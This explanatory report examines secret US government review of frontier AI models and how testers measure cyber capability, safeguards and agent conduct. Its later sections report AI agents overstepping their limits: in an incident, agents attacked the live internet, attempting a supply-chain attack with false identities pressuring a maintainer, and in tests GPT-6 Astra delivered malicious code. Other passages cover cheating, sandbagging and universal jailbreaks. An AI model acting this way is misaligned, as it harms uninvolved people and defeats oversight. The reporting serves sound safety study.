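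The government withheld the seven-page document under three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 1 protects classified material, Exemption 3 protects material that another law keeps secret, and Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and legal advice. The use of Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps only some passages are classified, such as any that describe the threshold, or officials may have classified the document later. Exemption 5 does not normally protect a policy that an agency has adopted, so the document could be a late draft.

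By the start of December the White House had not published the framework, and no full copy or revised version had become public. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials were by then also discussing a separate accord, which six companies had signed in September, on the companies' own internal controls.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-known model to go through a government review since the framework was ready. Rozen reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited the White House in the last week of July to discuss the tests and the company's upcoming models. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Astra reaching "Critical", the level above "High" on the company's own scale of cyber risk. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level in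 *Path to Astra* (2026).

Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes stricter safeguards on the general version, which refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers was to have the full hacking capabilities. That same week Altman told Axios that the company had submitted Astra for review and that the process had been "productive", according to CBS News.

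Altman's remark is nearly all that the public knows about the review, and it does not establish which part of the government examined the model. CBS News treats the review as part of the new framework, but Altman also spoke of working closely with the "safety institutes" in the United States and Britain, which suggests CAISI. Both CAISI and the agencies named in the order may have tested Astra.

OpenAI began releasing Astra 30 days after the meeting of 4 August. If the company waited for that meeting before submitting the model, the government had at most 30 days to review it before the release began. But OpenAI may have submitted it earlier, while the agencies were still finishing the framework.

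OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" under its own rules, but the NSA decides whether a model is a covered frontier model by applying a secret threshold for advanced hacking, which may be higher or lower. Given OpenAI's rating, it would be surprising if Astra fell below that threshold, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it is covered. The government has not revealed what it found, whether it tested Astra with the safeguards removed, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Neither the government nor OpenAI has to disclose the results or even that a review took place.

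It is also unclear whether the organisations that received Astra first were "trusted partners" as the order uses the term, and whether officials helped choose them. If they were, they had only a few days' head start on ordinary subscribers, and their main advantage would have been access to capabilities that are blocked in the general version.

Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the review made Astra any safer. OpenAI might have restricted the release anyway because of its own rating. British testers, by contrast, published some of their results for a pre-release version of Astra on 28 September. By December OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* summarises a ranking by the testing company Gray Swan that includes this model. It is not publicly known whether the US government reviewed it before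 its release.

### Should the rules be secret?

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House urging it to release the framework. The group's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption and lead to mistakes that openness would prevent. The news site Semafor noted that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines and cars.

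There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A benchmark that draws on the NSA's own hacking methods would reveal those methods to anyone who read it. Published tasks could also end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. A published threshold might tempt a company to keep its model's score just below the line.

All of this applies less strongly to a seven-page framework that officials have already shown to several companies. Its critics want to know which kinds of model it covers, who takes part, what the legal basis is and what happens when testers find a problem. An attacker would learn very little from the answers. The government could remove any sensitive passages and publish the rest, though it maintained in its letter of 30 October that it could not reasonably separate any part for release.

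The NSA has shown that it can warn the public without revealing methods. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, it announced in early December that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, and said in a joint statement with other officials that the danger was not immediate and widespread. No public evidence connects these discoveries to the reviews under Section 3, but a similar short notice after a review could name the model, the agency and the general result.

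Semafor defends the secrecy on different grounds. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities for attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. This reading of the order is plausible and explains the secrecy better than the fear of leaked test questions does. But if the purpose is to give officials an early look, their review is no evidence that a model is safe to release, which weakens any reassurance the scheme might offer the public.

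Axios reported that companies want to know early whether a model in development is likely to be covered, so that they can plan for the review. Firms could ask about this at the August meeting, but smaller developers that were not there have to guess. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, however.

The order does not give the executive branch power to choose which companies can release their products, and no developer has publicly described a refusal under the framework. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) goes further than this evidence when it claims that the executive branch is now making that choice. Officials could still put informal pressure on a company that depends on government contracts or fears export controls. Publishing the framework would help show whether the written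 rules leave room for such pressure, but it could not rule out pressure applied in private.

### The NSA's double role

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an October policy proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it. On paper, the Treasury and CISA share the work of building the benchmark, and other officials advise on the decision. The proposal's main point still holds, because nobody outside the government can check the result.

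This kind of testing is easy to get wrong. If the tasks are too hard or the testers give a model poor tools, a dangerous model may score below the threshold and reach the public without a review. If the tasks are too easy, so many models may qualify that testers can't examine each one properly. Outside researchers often find such faults in public benchmarks, but only people with clearance can look for them in a classified one.

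The NSA also wants to use the models. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August. According to a New York Times report cited by Defense One, the agency was already using a version of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that breaks into foreign networks sometimes has a reason to leave a software flaw unrepaired, even when an American water company runs the same software. The NSA may also hold a model for up to 30 days while almost nobody else outside the developer has it.

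The terms of access determine whether the NSA may use such a model for its own operations during that time. The order requires terms on "use" but leaves their content to the framework, whose text is unpublished. There is no public evidence that the agency has used a model from the scheme for spying. Kosiba did not name any developer that had supplied an unreleased model, and his remarks did not establish that the scheme was fully operating.

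The case for the NSA's role is that few organisations know as much about how real attacks work, and its defensive work gives it strong reasons to want many flaws fixed. A civilian tester such as CAISI would have less of a conflict of interest but would still need the NSA's secret knowledge to judge the most advanced attacks.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in outside assessors while leaving the final decision to the agencies. It suggests federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which work for the government under long-term contracts. These centres already have secure buildings and specialists in AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on money from the developers. The Federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, which is a drawback when access lasts at most 30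 days.

The centres would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because under the proposal they would be chosen by the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to. They could probably catch a badly designed task or a scoring error, but they would be in a weaker position to object if the NSA's interest in using a model influenced its judgement of the risks.

### Who gets a model first

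The order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The choice matters because an organisation with early access can find and repair flaws in its own systems while others wait. US power companies spent months asking for access to Mythos. A developer might favour its largest customers, and officials might favour companies on good terms with the administration. Protect Democracy raises the concern about officials, citing the administration's past retaliation against AI companies that limited the use of their technology.

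The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the heads of the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for deciding which organisations get access to a powerful model. The criteria would be "function-based", so an organisation would qualify through its work, such as running a water system, rather than its connections. The government could publish the criteria without naming the partners, so that attackers would not get a list of who has access.

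Even with criteria, someone would still have to decide who gets the model first, for example whether a large power company should come before a hundred small ones. Far more hospitals, banks and utilities could qualify than a developer could supply and supervise in a few weeks, and some of them lack the staff to use the model or keep it secure. But if the criteria were published, an organisation that was left out could at least ask why.

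Axios' sources did not know whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. If UK AISI is one of the "other trusted partners", the order's sequence puts British testers after American ones. That would match the White House's reported request in September that OpenAI and Anthropic make British testers wait.

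## How is a model's hacking ability measured?

The tasks in the US government's benchmark are classified, but UK AISI and CAISI have published enough about their own tests to show how testers arrive at a score. They use four kinds of test, ranging from written questions to attacks on whole simulated networks. The more realistic tests take longer to build and run, so there are fewer of them and their results are less certain.

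### From exam questions to simulated networks

The simplest test is a written exam, in which testers give a model hundreds of questions and a program marks the answers. AISI calls this a common way to assess a model quickly. Testers might show the model a few lines of code and ask what is wrong with them. A model that fails most of these questions is unlikely to be good at hacking, but a good mark is only weak evidence that a model can hack. It may recognise a missing length check and still be unable to exploit one, because an attack takes many steps and first attempts often fail.

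Capture-the-flag tasks require the model to act. Testers hide a flag, a string of letters and numbers, in a small simulated system, and give the model access to it and a set of tools. In the water company's case, the flag might be in a file that only someone who had broken into the meter program could read. The model succeeds if it submits the right string, so marking is easy.

The suite described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* has 96 such tasks, in areas such as website security, cryptography and the analysis of programs without their source code. For comparisons over time AISI uses 70 of them, which it grades by the experience a person would need:

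- 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security.
- 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field.
- 19 suit someone with three to ten years.
- 8 suit an expert with more than ten years.

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview completed such tasks 73% of the time. But each task tests only one of the many skills a real attacker has to combine. The agent also starts with the information that someone has planted a flaw in the system for it to find.

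CAISI tests models on real software with ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 for each flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen markers record its progress, from reaching the flawed code to running an attacker's own commands. The score is the percentage of markers that the model reaches.

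V8 is a much harder target than a system built for an exercise. But the patch shows where the flaw is, so a high score is evidence of skill at writing exploits and little evidence of skill at finding flaws. Finding flaws is harder to measure because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a browser contains, so testers can't calculate what share a model has found, and a specialist has to check whether each reported flaw is real. This is why the evidence on Mythos Preview's discoveries consisted of totals and single cases, such as curl.

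Cyber ranges are the most realistic of the four. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take control of all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers record how many steps the agent completes and whether it finishes. A second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment.

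A good result on a range shows that a model can sustain a long attack, but only on a network that its designers built with a route to the end. Ranges also test the model alone, whereas a moderately skilled criminal could help an agent when it got stuck, and the two together might do better than either alone.

### How much do ten attempts prove?

AISI allows each attempt at The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

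AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. It finished in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The earlier checkpoint had never completed it, but that is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

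In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had by then completed the cyber range The Last Ones. The best of them, which the report does not name, finished it in six and seven of ten attempts. As of late November, AISI's blog listed no later result on this range.

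| Model | Attempts completed | 95% interval for the true rate | Average steps, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% | 17 |

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, a standard way to show how far a success rate from a few attempts may be from the true one. If a model succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the limits are

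(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For three successes in ten attempts, this gives a range of 11% to 60%, and for six, 31% to 83%. The ranges overlap widely, so these attempts alone don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better. Fisher's exact test compares the results more directly and supports the same conclusion. If the checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely.

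Testers would need about 40 attempts with each version to have a good chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. AISI put the cost of a full run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at roughly $85, so 40 runs would cost about $3,400. A government institute can afford that, even if newer models cost several times as much. Staff time may limit testing more than money does, since someone has to check what the agent did in each run.

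An attacker may care more about succeeding once than about the average success rate. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). Against a real company the chance would probably be lower, since a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

### Time horizons

A success rate depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks in the test. A time horizon reduces this problem by relating success to the length of a task, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its capture-the-flag tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line along which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In its simplest form the curve is

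p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, which requires (t/h)ᵏ to equal 1/4. The 80% horizon is therefore h divided by 4^(1/k).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and k is 1, so that each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. The odds of success are even on an eight-hour task, two to one on a four-hour task and four to one on a two-hour task. Four to one is an 80% chance, so the 80% horizon is two hours. If k were 2, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be four hours. Two testers with the same results can therefore publish very different horizons for a model if one reports the 50% horizon and the other reports the 80% horizon.

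AISI mostly reports 80% horizons. It estimated a 16-minute horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, using a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The 16 minutes refer to an expert's working time, and the agent may take more or less.

AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, which implies that the best models' horizon grows almost sixfold in a year rather than almost threefold. The newer estimate starts from late 2024 and doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software tasks of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

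AISI could not determine how far Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends, because its suite contained only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Testers place the curve by finding the task length at which a model starts to fail, and these models failed too rarely for testers to do that.

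### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

Most of the hacking scores CAISI has published come from its reports on Chinese models, which it compares with American ones. In the first report, from September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged furthest behind the American models in software engineering and hacking. It went on to report on Kimi K2 Thinking in December and on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026.

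The reports use several benchmarks besides ExploitBench. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, and CVE-Bench consists of publicly recorded flaws in real software. CTF-Archive, which CAISI developed, has 285 difficult challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University.

| Chinese model | Test | Its score | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CVE-Bench | 50.5% | Claude Opus 4 66.7%, GPT-5 65.6%, gpt-oss 42.2% |
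| Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench | 40.0% | GPT-5 73.5%, gpt-oss 49.5%, Claude Opus 4 46.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive | 32% (partly estimated) | GPT-5.5 71%, Claude Opus 4.6 46%, GPT-5.4 mini 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | CTF-Archive | 39.3% | GPT-5.5 70.5%, Mythos Preview 65.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench | 21.4% | Mythos Preview 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1% |

The best American model led in every row by at least 16 percentage points. Kimi K3 later narrowed the gap a little, scoring 32% on ExploitBench. But it didn't run an attacker's own commands, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models did so on an average of 20.

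CAISI's summaries don't always match its numbers. It called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking. The two models scored the same on Cybench, but on CVE-Bench Kimi scored 50.5% and DeepSeek 36.7%.

CAISI ranks models across many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from exam design. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). Statistical software then finds the values that best fit all the results. CAISI rescales the abilities so that a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of success on the same task.

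In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points across all subjects combined, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5's odds of succeeding at a task are about 14 times DeepSeek's, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek's model has an even chance. CAISI compared DeepSeek's score with the trend for American models and concluded that the model was about eight months behind.

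A single ability score is convenient but omits how a model's ability varies between kinds of task. The method assumes that a model with a higher score is more likely to succeed at each task. In the GLM-5.2 report, however, Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, while GPT-5.5 was level or slightly ahead on capture-the-flag tasks. An official worried about attacks on browsers would want to know about this difference, but the combined score doesn't show it.

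There is also little data on hacking. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of one hacking benchmark and estimated the full score with the same statistical method. The combined hacking score for Kimi K3 comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. GLM-5.2 has two published scores on that benchmark, 21.4% in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint one, and neither report explains the difference.

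CAISI ran the comparison tests in the GLM-5.2 report with the American models' external safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off. The refusals trained into those models remained, so their scores may be slightly too low.

For its DeepSeek report, CAISI sensibly chose its benchmarks in advance, kept the tools and budgets equal, and reproduced one of the developer's own results to check that it was running the model properly. Its mission to advance American leadership in AI might give it a reason to make Chinese models look weak, but AISI's tests make such bias less likely. Using its own tasks, AISI also found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking skills, though it ranked GLM-5.2 somewhat lower on its ranges.

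### What distorts a score?

Changing the computing budget can affect a score more than changing the model. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, studied the effect of letting agents run for longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so equal gains required ever larger increases in tokens.

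A low token limit reduces performance most on long tasks. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI keeps the limit at 2.5 million for its time horizons so that results stay comparable and the best models still fail sometimes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million lifts the 80% horizon of the best models from about two hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite in May took 12 hours.

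The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget, so the horizon's doubling time is about five-eighths as long. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. They recommend publishing a curve of scores across many budgets instead of a single score, and comparing models only at the same budget.

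Token budgets are hard to match because AISI and CAISI count tokens differently. In its capture-the-flag tests, AISI counts every token in full, whereas CAISI gives a low weight to text that an agent rereads. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens and rereads a million tokens of material until its input totals 20 million, it uses about 20 million tokens by AISI's count but only 830,000 by CAISI's.

A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that runs it as an agent. The scaffold gives the model access to a command line and may summarise its earlier work when there is too much to process at once. AISI and CAISI generally use simple scaffolds that suit many models, and a well-funded attacker might build a better one. Prompt wording also affects scores. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics benchmarks without a prompt supplied by its developer.

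Testers can give models more realistic help, such as the open internet access a human attacker would have. AISI did this in one comparison of two ranges, with seven models and 122 runs, and also switched off the developers' classifiers.

The Last Ones has no defenders, which pushes scores up. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes an open set of ranges with some defences on the machines. Agents got past some of these defences but left warning signs that defenders could notice. They also struggled to sustain a long attack once inside, and their results varied widely from run to run.

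Newer models don't necessarily overcome this weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model scored 52% for evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which scored 51%. AISI announced in the spring that it was building ranges with active defences, but by late November its blog listed no results from them.

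Tasks that a model has seen in training can also inflate its score, particularly on public benchmarks such as ExploitBench and CTF-Archive and on old flaws that people have discussed online. DeepSeek's V4 Pro appeared to trail American models by two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but by eight months on CAISI's selection, which included unpublished tasks. Memorised answers could explain part of this difference, as could DeepSeek choosing tests that suited its model.

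*GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, reports a larger drop, with OpenAI's model scoring 100% on one hacking benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. This looks like evidence of memorisation, though the new version may simply be harder.

Some agents can work out that they are being tested. When AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. A model that recognised a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has evaluated ten ways to detect this. Its reports on hacking tasks describe no cases of sandbagging, though successful sandbagging would be hard to spot.

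Cheating can inflate a model's score, because a model that obtains the flag by breaking a task's rules is credited with a success without showing the skill being tested. In AISI's hacking tests, the rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* states that staff review the transcripts of all published capability tests by hand and that, to the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated a published result. This review takes time, and it will get harder if models find subtler ways to cheat.

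Finally, a benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly every task, and it can no longer distinguish between them. By July, the most capable American models already averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. Testers can lower the budget to make old tasks difficult again, as AISI does for its time horizons, but the scores then understate what the models can do. Writing harder tasks is a better solution, but it is slow and expensive.

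### What can a threshold establish?

An agency that sets a threshold on such a score also has to specify the test conditions. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That model would fall below a 20% threshold with the smaller budget but might pass it with the larger one. The agency would also have to specify which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has and which safeguards are switched off.

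Under fixed conditions, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If an agent completes a range without cheating, the model has the skill to attack a similar network. If the agent fails, the model may lack the skill, or the agent may have had too few tokens, a poor scaffold or bad luck. A score below the threshold therefore doesn't show that a model is harmless. The result also applies only to the version tested.

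Chance matters most when a model scores near the threshold. If an agency set its threshold at completing The Last Ones half the time, neither three nor six successes in ten would show whether a model had reached it, because both intervals include 50%. A cautious agency could treat a model as over the threshold whenever the upper end of its interval was above 50%, which would include both results. Under EO 14409 a false alarm would do little harm, since the label leads only to voluntary early access. If the label could block a release, the agency would have good reason to run many more attempts before applying it.

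A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. When AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview in April, no other model had completed The Last Ones. By July several had, including one from China. Before long, most new models might pass, and the label would no longer identify unusual ones. The agency could raise the threshold as models improve to keep the number of reviews manageable, but it might then exempt from review a model as capable as the one that alarmed finance ministries in April 2026.

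Even an accurate score doesn't predict how much harm a release will cause. Epoch AI reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch brought no catastrophe. This doesn't show that the skill is harmless, since GPT-5.5 was released with safeguards. A threshold score can still help officials choose which models to examine more closely.

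## How do testers check safeguards and conduct?

A hacking score does not show whether a model's safeguards would stop a criminal or whether an agent would stay within its authorised scope, so testers check each separately.

### Attacking the safeguards

Testers try to get harmful help from the public version of a model, which they call red-teaming. One successful request proves little, because the developer can block it the next day. Red-teamers therefore look for a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round a model's safety rules.

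AISI measures how long its experts need to find a way past a model's safeguards. That time rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, according to a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection varied between companies.

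The number of hours experts need to break a model's safeguards is useful for comparing two models that the same team has attacked. It is a poor guide to how long the safeguards will last in public use, where thousands of people may try to break them and one may publish a method that works. Attack methods also improve. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so safeguards that took its experts hours to break in 2025 might now take an attacker much less time.

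Testers tell the developer what they found, and the developer can retrain the model, adjust a classifier or redesign the product. In July 2025 CAISI's specialists tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Early access had helped them learn how the system was built before they attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which under certain circumstances could have let a skilled attacker take control of the systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

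At first, CAISI's team thought OpenAI's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. After more analysis, the team built an attack that worked about half the time. In a shorter test, the team might have recorded both flaws as harmless. OpenAI counts the work among the "real-world security improvements" from its voluntary agreements, along with quick exchanges to resolve the vulnerabilities and joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse.

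The victim of such an attack would have been an honest user, so the case is closer to a test of whether outsiders can hijack a model than to a test of its refusals. The account also comes from OpenAI, which was describing a success. But unlike CAISI's general announcements about its agreements, it gives a concrete example of a government tester finding a serious weakness that a developer had missed.

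### The accident of July 2026

An agent's conduct is harder to test, because the tester has to anticipate what it might do wrong. AISI discovered one possibility by accident.

From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents in the institute's comparison of two cyber ranges took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

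This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target through software that the target relies on. Suppose an agent can't break into the water company's meter program, but the program uses a free component maintained by a volunteer. If the agent adds malicious code to the component, the code reaches the water company with the next update. It also reaches everyone else who uses the component, though neither they nor the volunteer agreed to take part in a test.

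Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about a fifth, included at least one such action, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with other models. These rates are less reliable than they appear, because most of the actions came from one agent's long effort and the runs were not independent. Later agents found and used accounts and material that earlier ones had left online.

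The test conditions made the behaviour more likely. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given agents internet access so that they could download tools. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise appear to have no solution within its scope, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. The instructions listed the networks that agents could attack and some systems that were off limits (OpenAI, 2026), but they did not explain what the internet access was for. AISI said it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

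### Repeating the mistake safely

AISI then built a test based on the accident. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a difficult hacking exercise. Its earlier attempts have failed, and it appears to have internet access that nobody meant to give it. There is no real network. Another model, mainly Claude Opus 5, makes up the replies of every computer, website and person the agent contacts. The researchers ran each scenario five times and recorded how far the agent went, from looking up an outside project's maintainer to delivering malicious code.

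Testers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with its cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra delivered malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which the testers ran on fewer scenarios, never did.

A score like this depends on ability as well as willingness. Many runs ended because the agent could not complete an earlier step within its limit of 200 turns, so the true rates could be higher. A more skilled model may therefore do worse on the test without being more willing to break the rules.

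Clearer instructions greatly reduced misbehaviour. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early trials, it acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Anyone who runs an agent can easily add such a sentence, but it would be unwise to rely on it alone, because 8% is still a high rate of attacks on outside targets.

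In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, while the two older models never asked before acting. The only answer it could receive was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. It sometimes noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. A person at the keyboard could have refused, but agents are useful largely because they can work unattended. Souly and colleagues note that such automatic messages are standard in tests of agents.

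OpenAI's own tests ranked its models in the opposite order. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket. OpenAI also reports in Astra's system card, the technical document published with the model, that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

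Both sets of results may be right. An agent can behave well on everyday coding and still break the rules when a task seems impossible and a forbidden route is open, and AISI designed its scenarios to create that situation. OpenAI's system card mentioned independent tests in which Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, but Socket noted that the launch announcement left them out. A customer who read only the announcement would have formed too favourable an impression.

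### What do these results mean for ordinary users?

The public version of Astra has the classifiers that AISI switched off. Souly and colleagues think these would probably have blocked much of the behaviour they saw. Anthropic later checked its own safeguards against three real breaches that its models had committed during tests. It found that the cyber classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and that separate classifiers, which detect dangerous actions by its coding agent, would have blocked two. The testers had told the models to carry out a cyberattack, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely without that instruction.

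The risk is therefore lower for a person asking for help with a spreadsheet than for an organisation that runs a powerful model with fewer restrictions. AISI warns about agents used in internal research or in settings with privileged access. The most obvious users of such agents are developers' own staff and professional security testers. The trusted partners under EO 14409 could also be among them, if they receive models with relaxed hacking safeguards to search for flaws in their own systems.

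### Can testers believe a model's explanation?

During the July accident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. If the test was confusing enough to make that a reasonable conclusion, the fault lay mostly with the test, but otherwise the model might do the same thing elsewhere.

AISI investigated by replaying the incident in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the record of the run just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

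After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section to the summary telling it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

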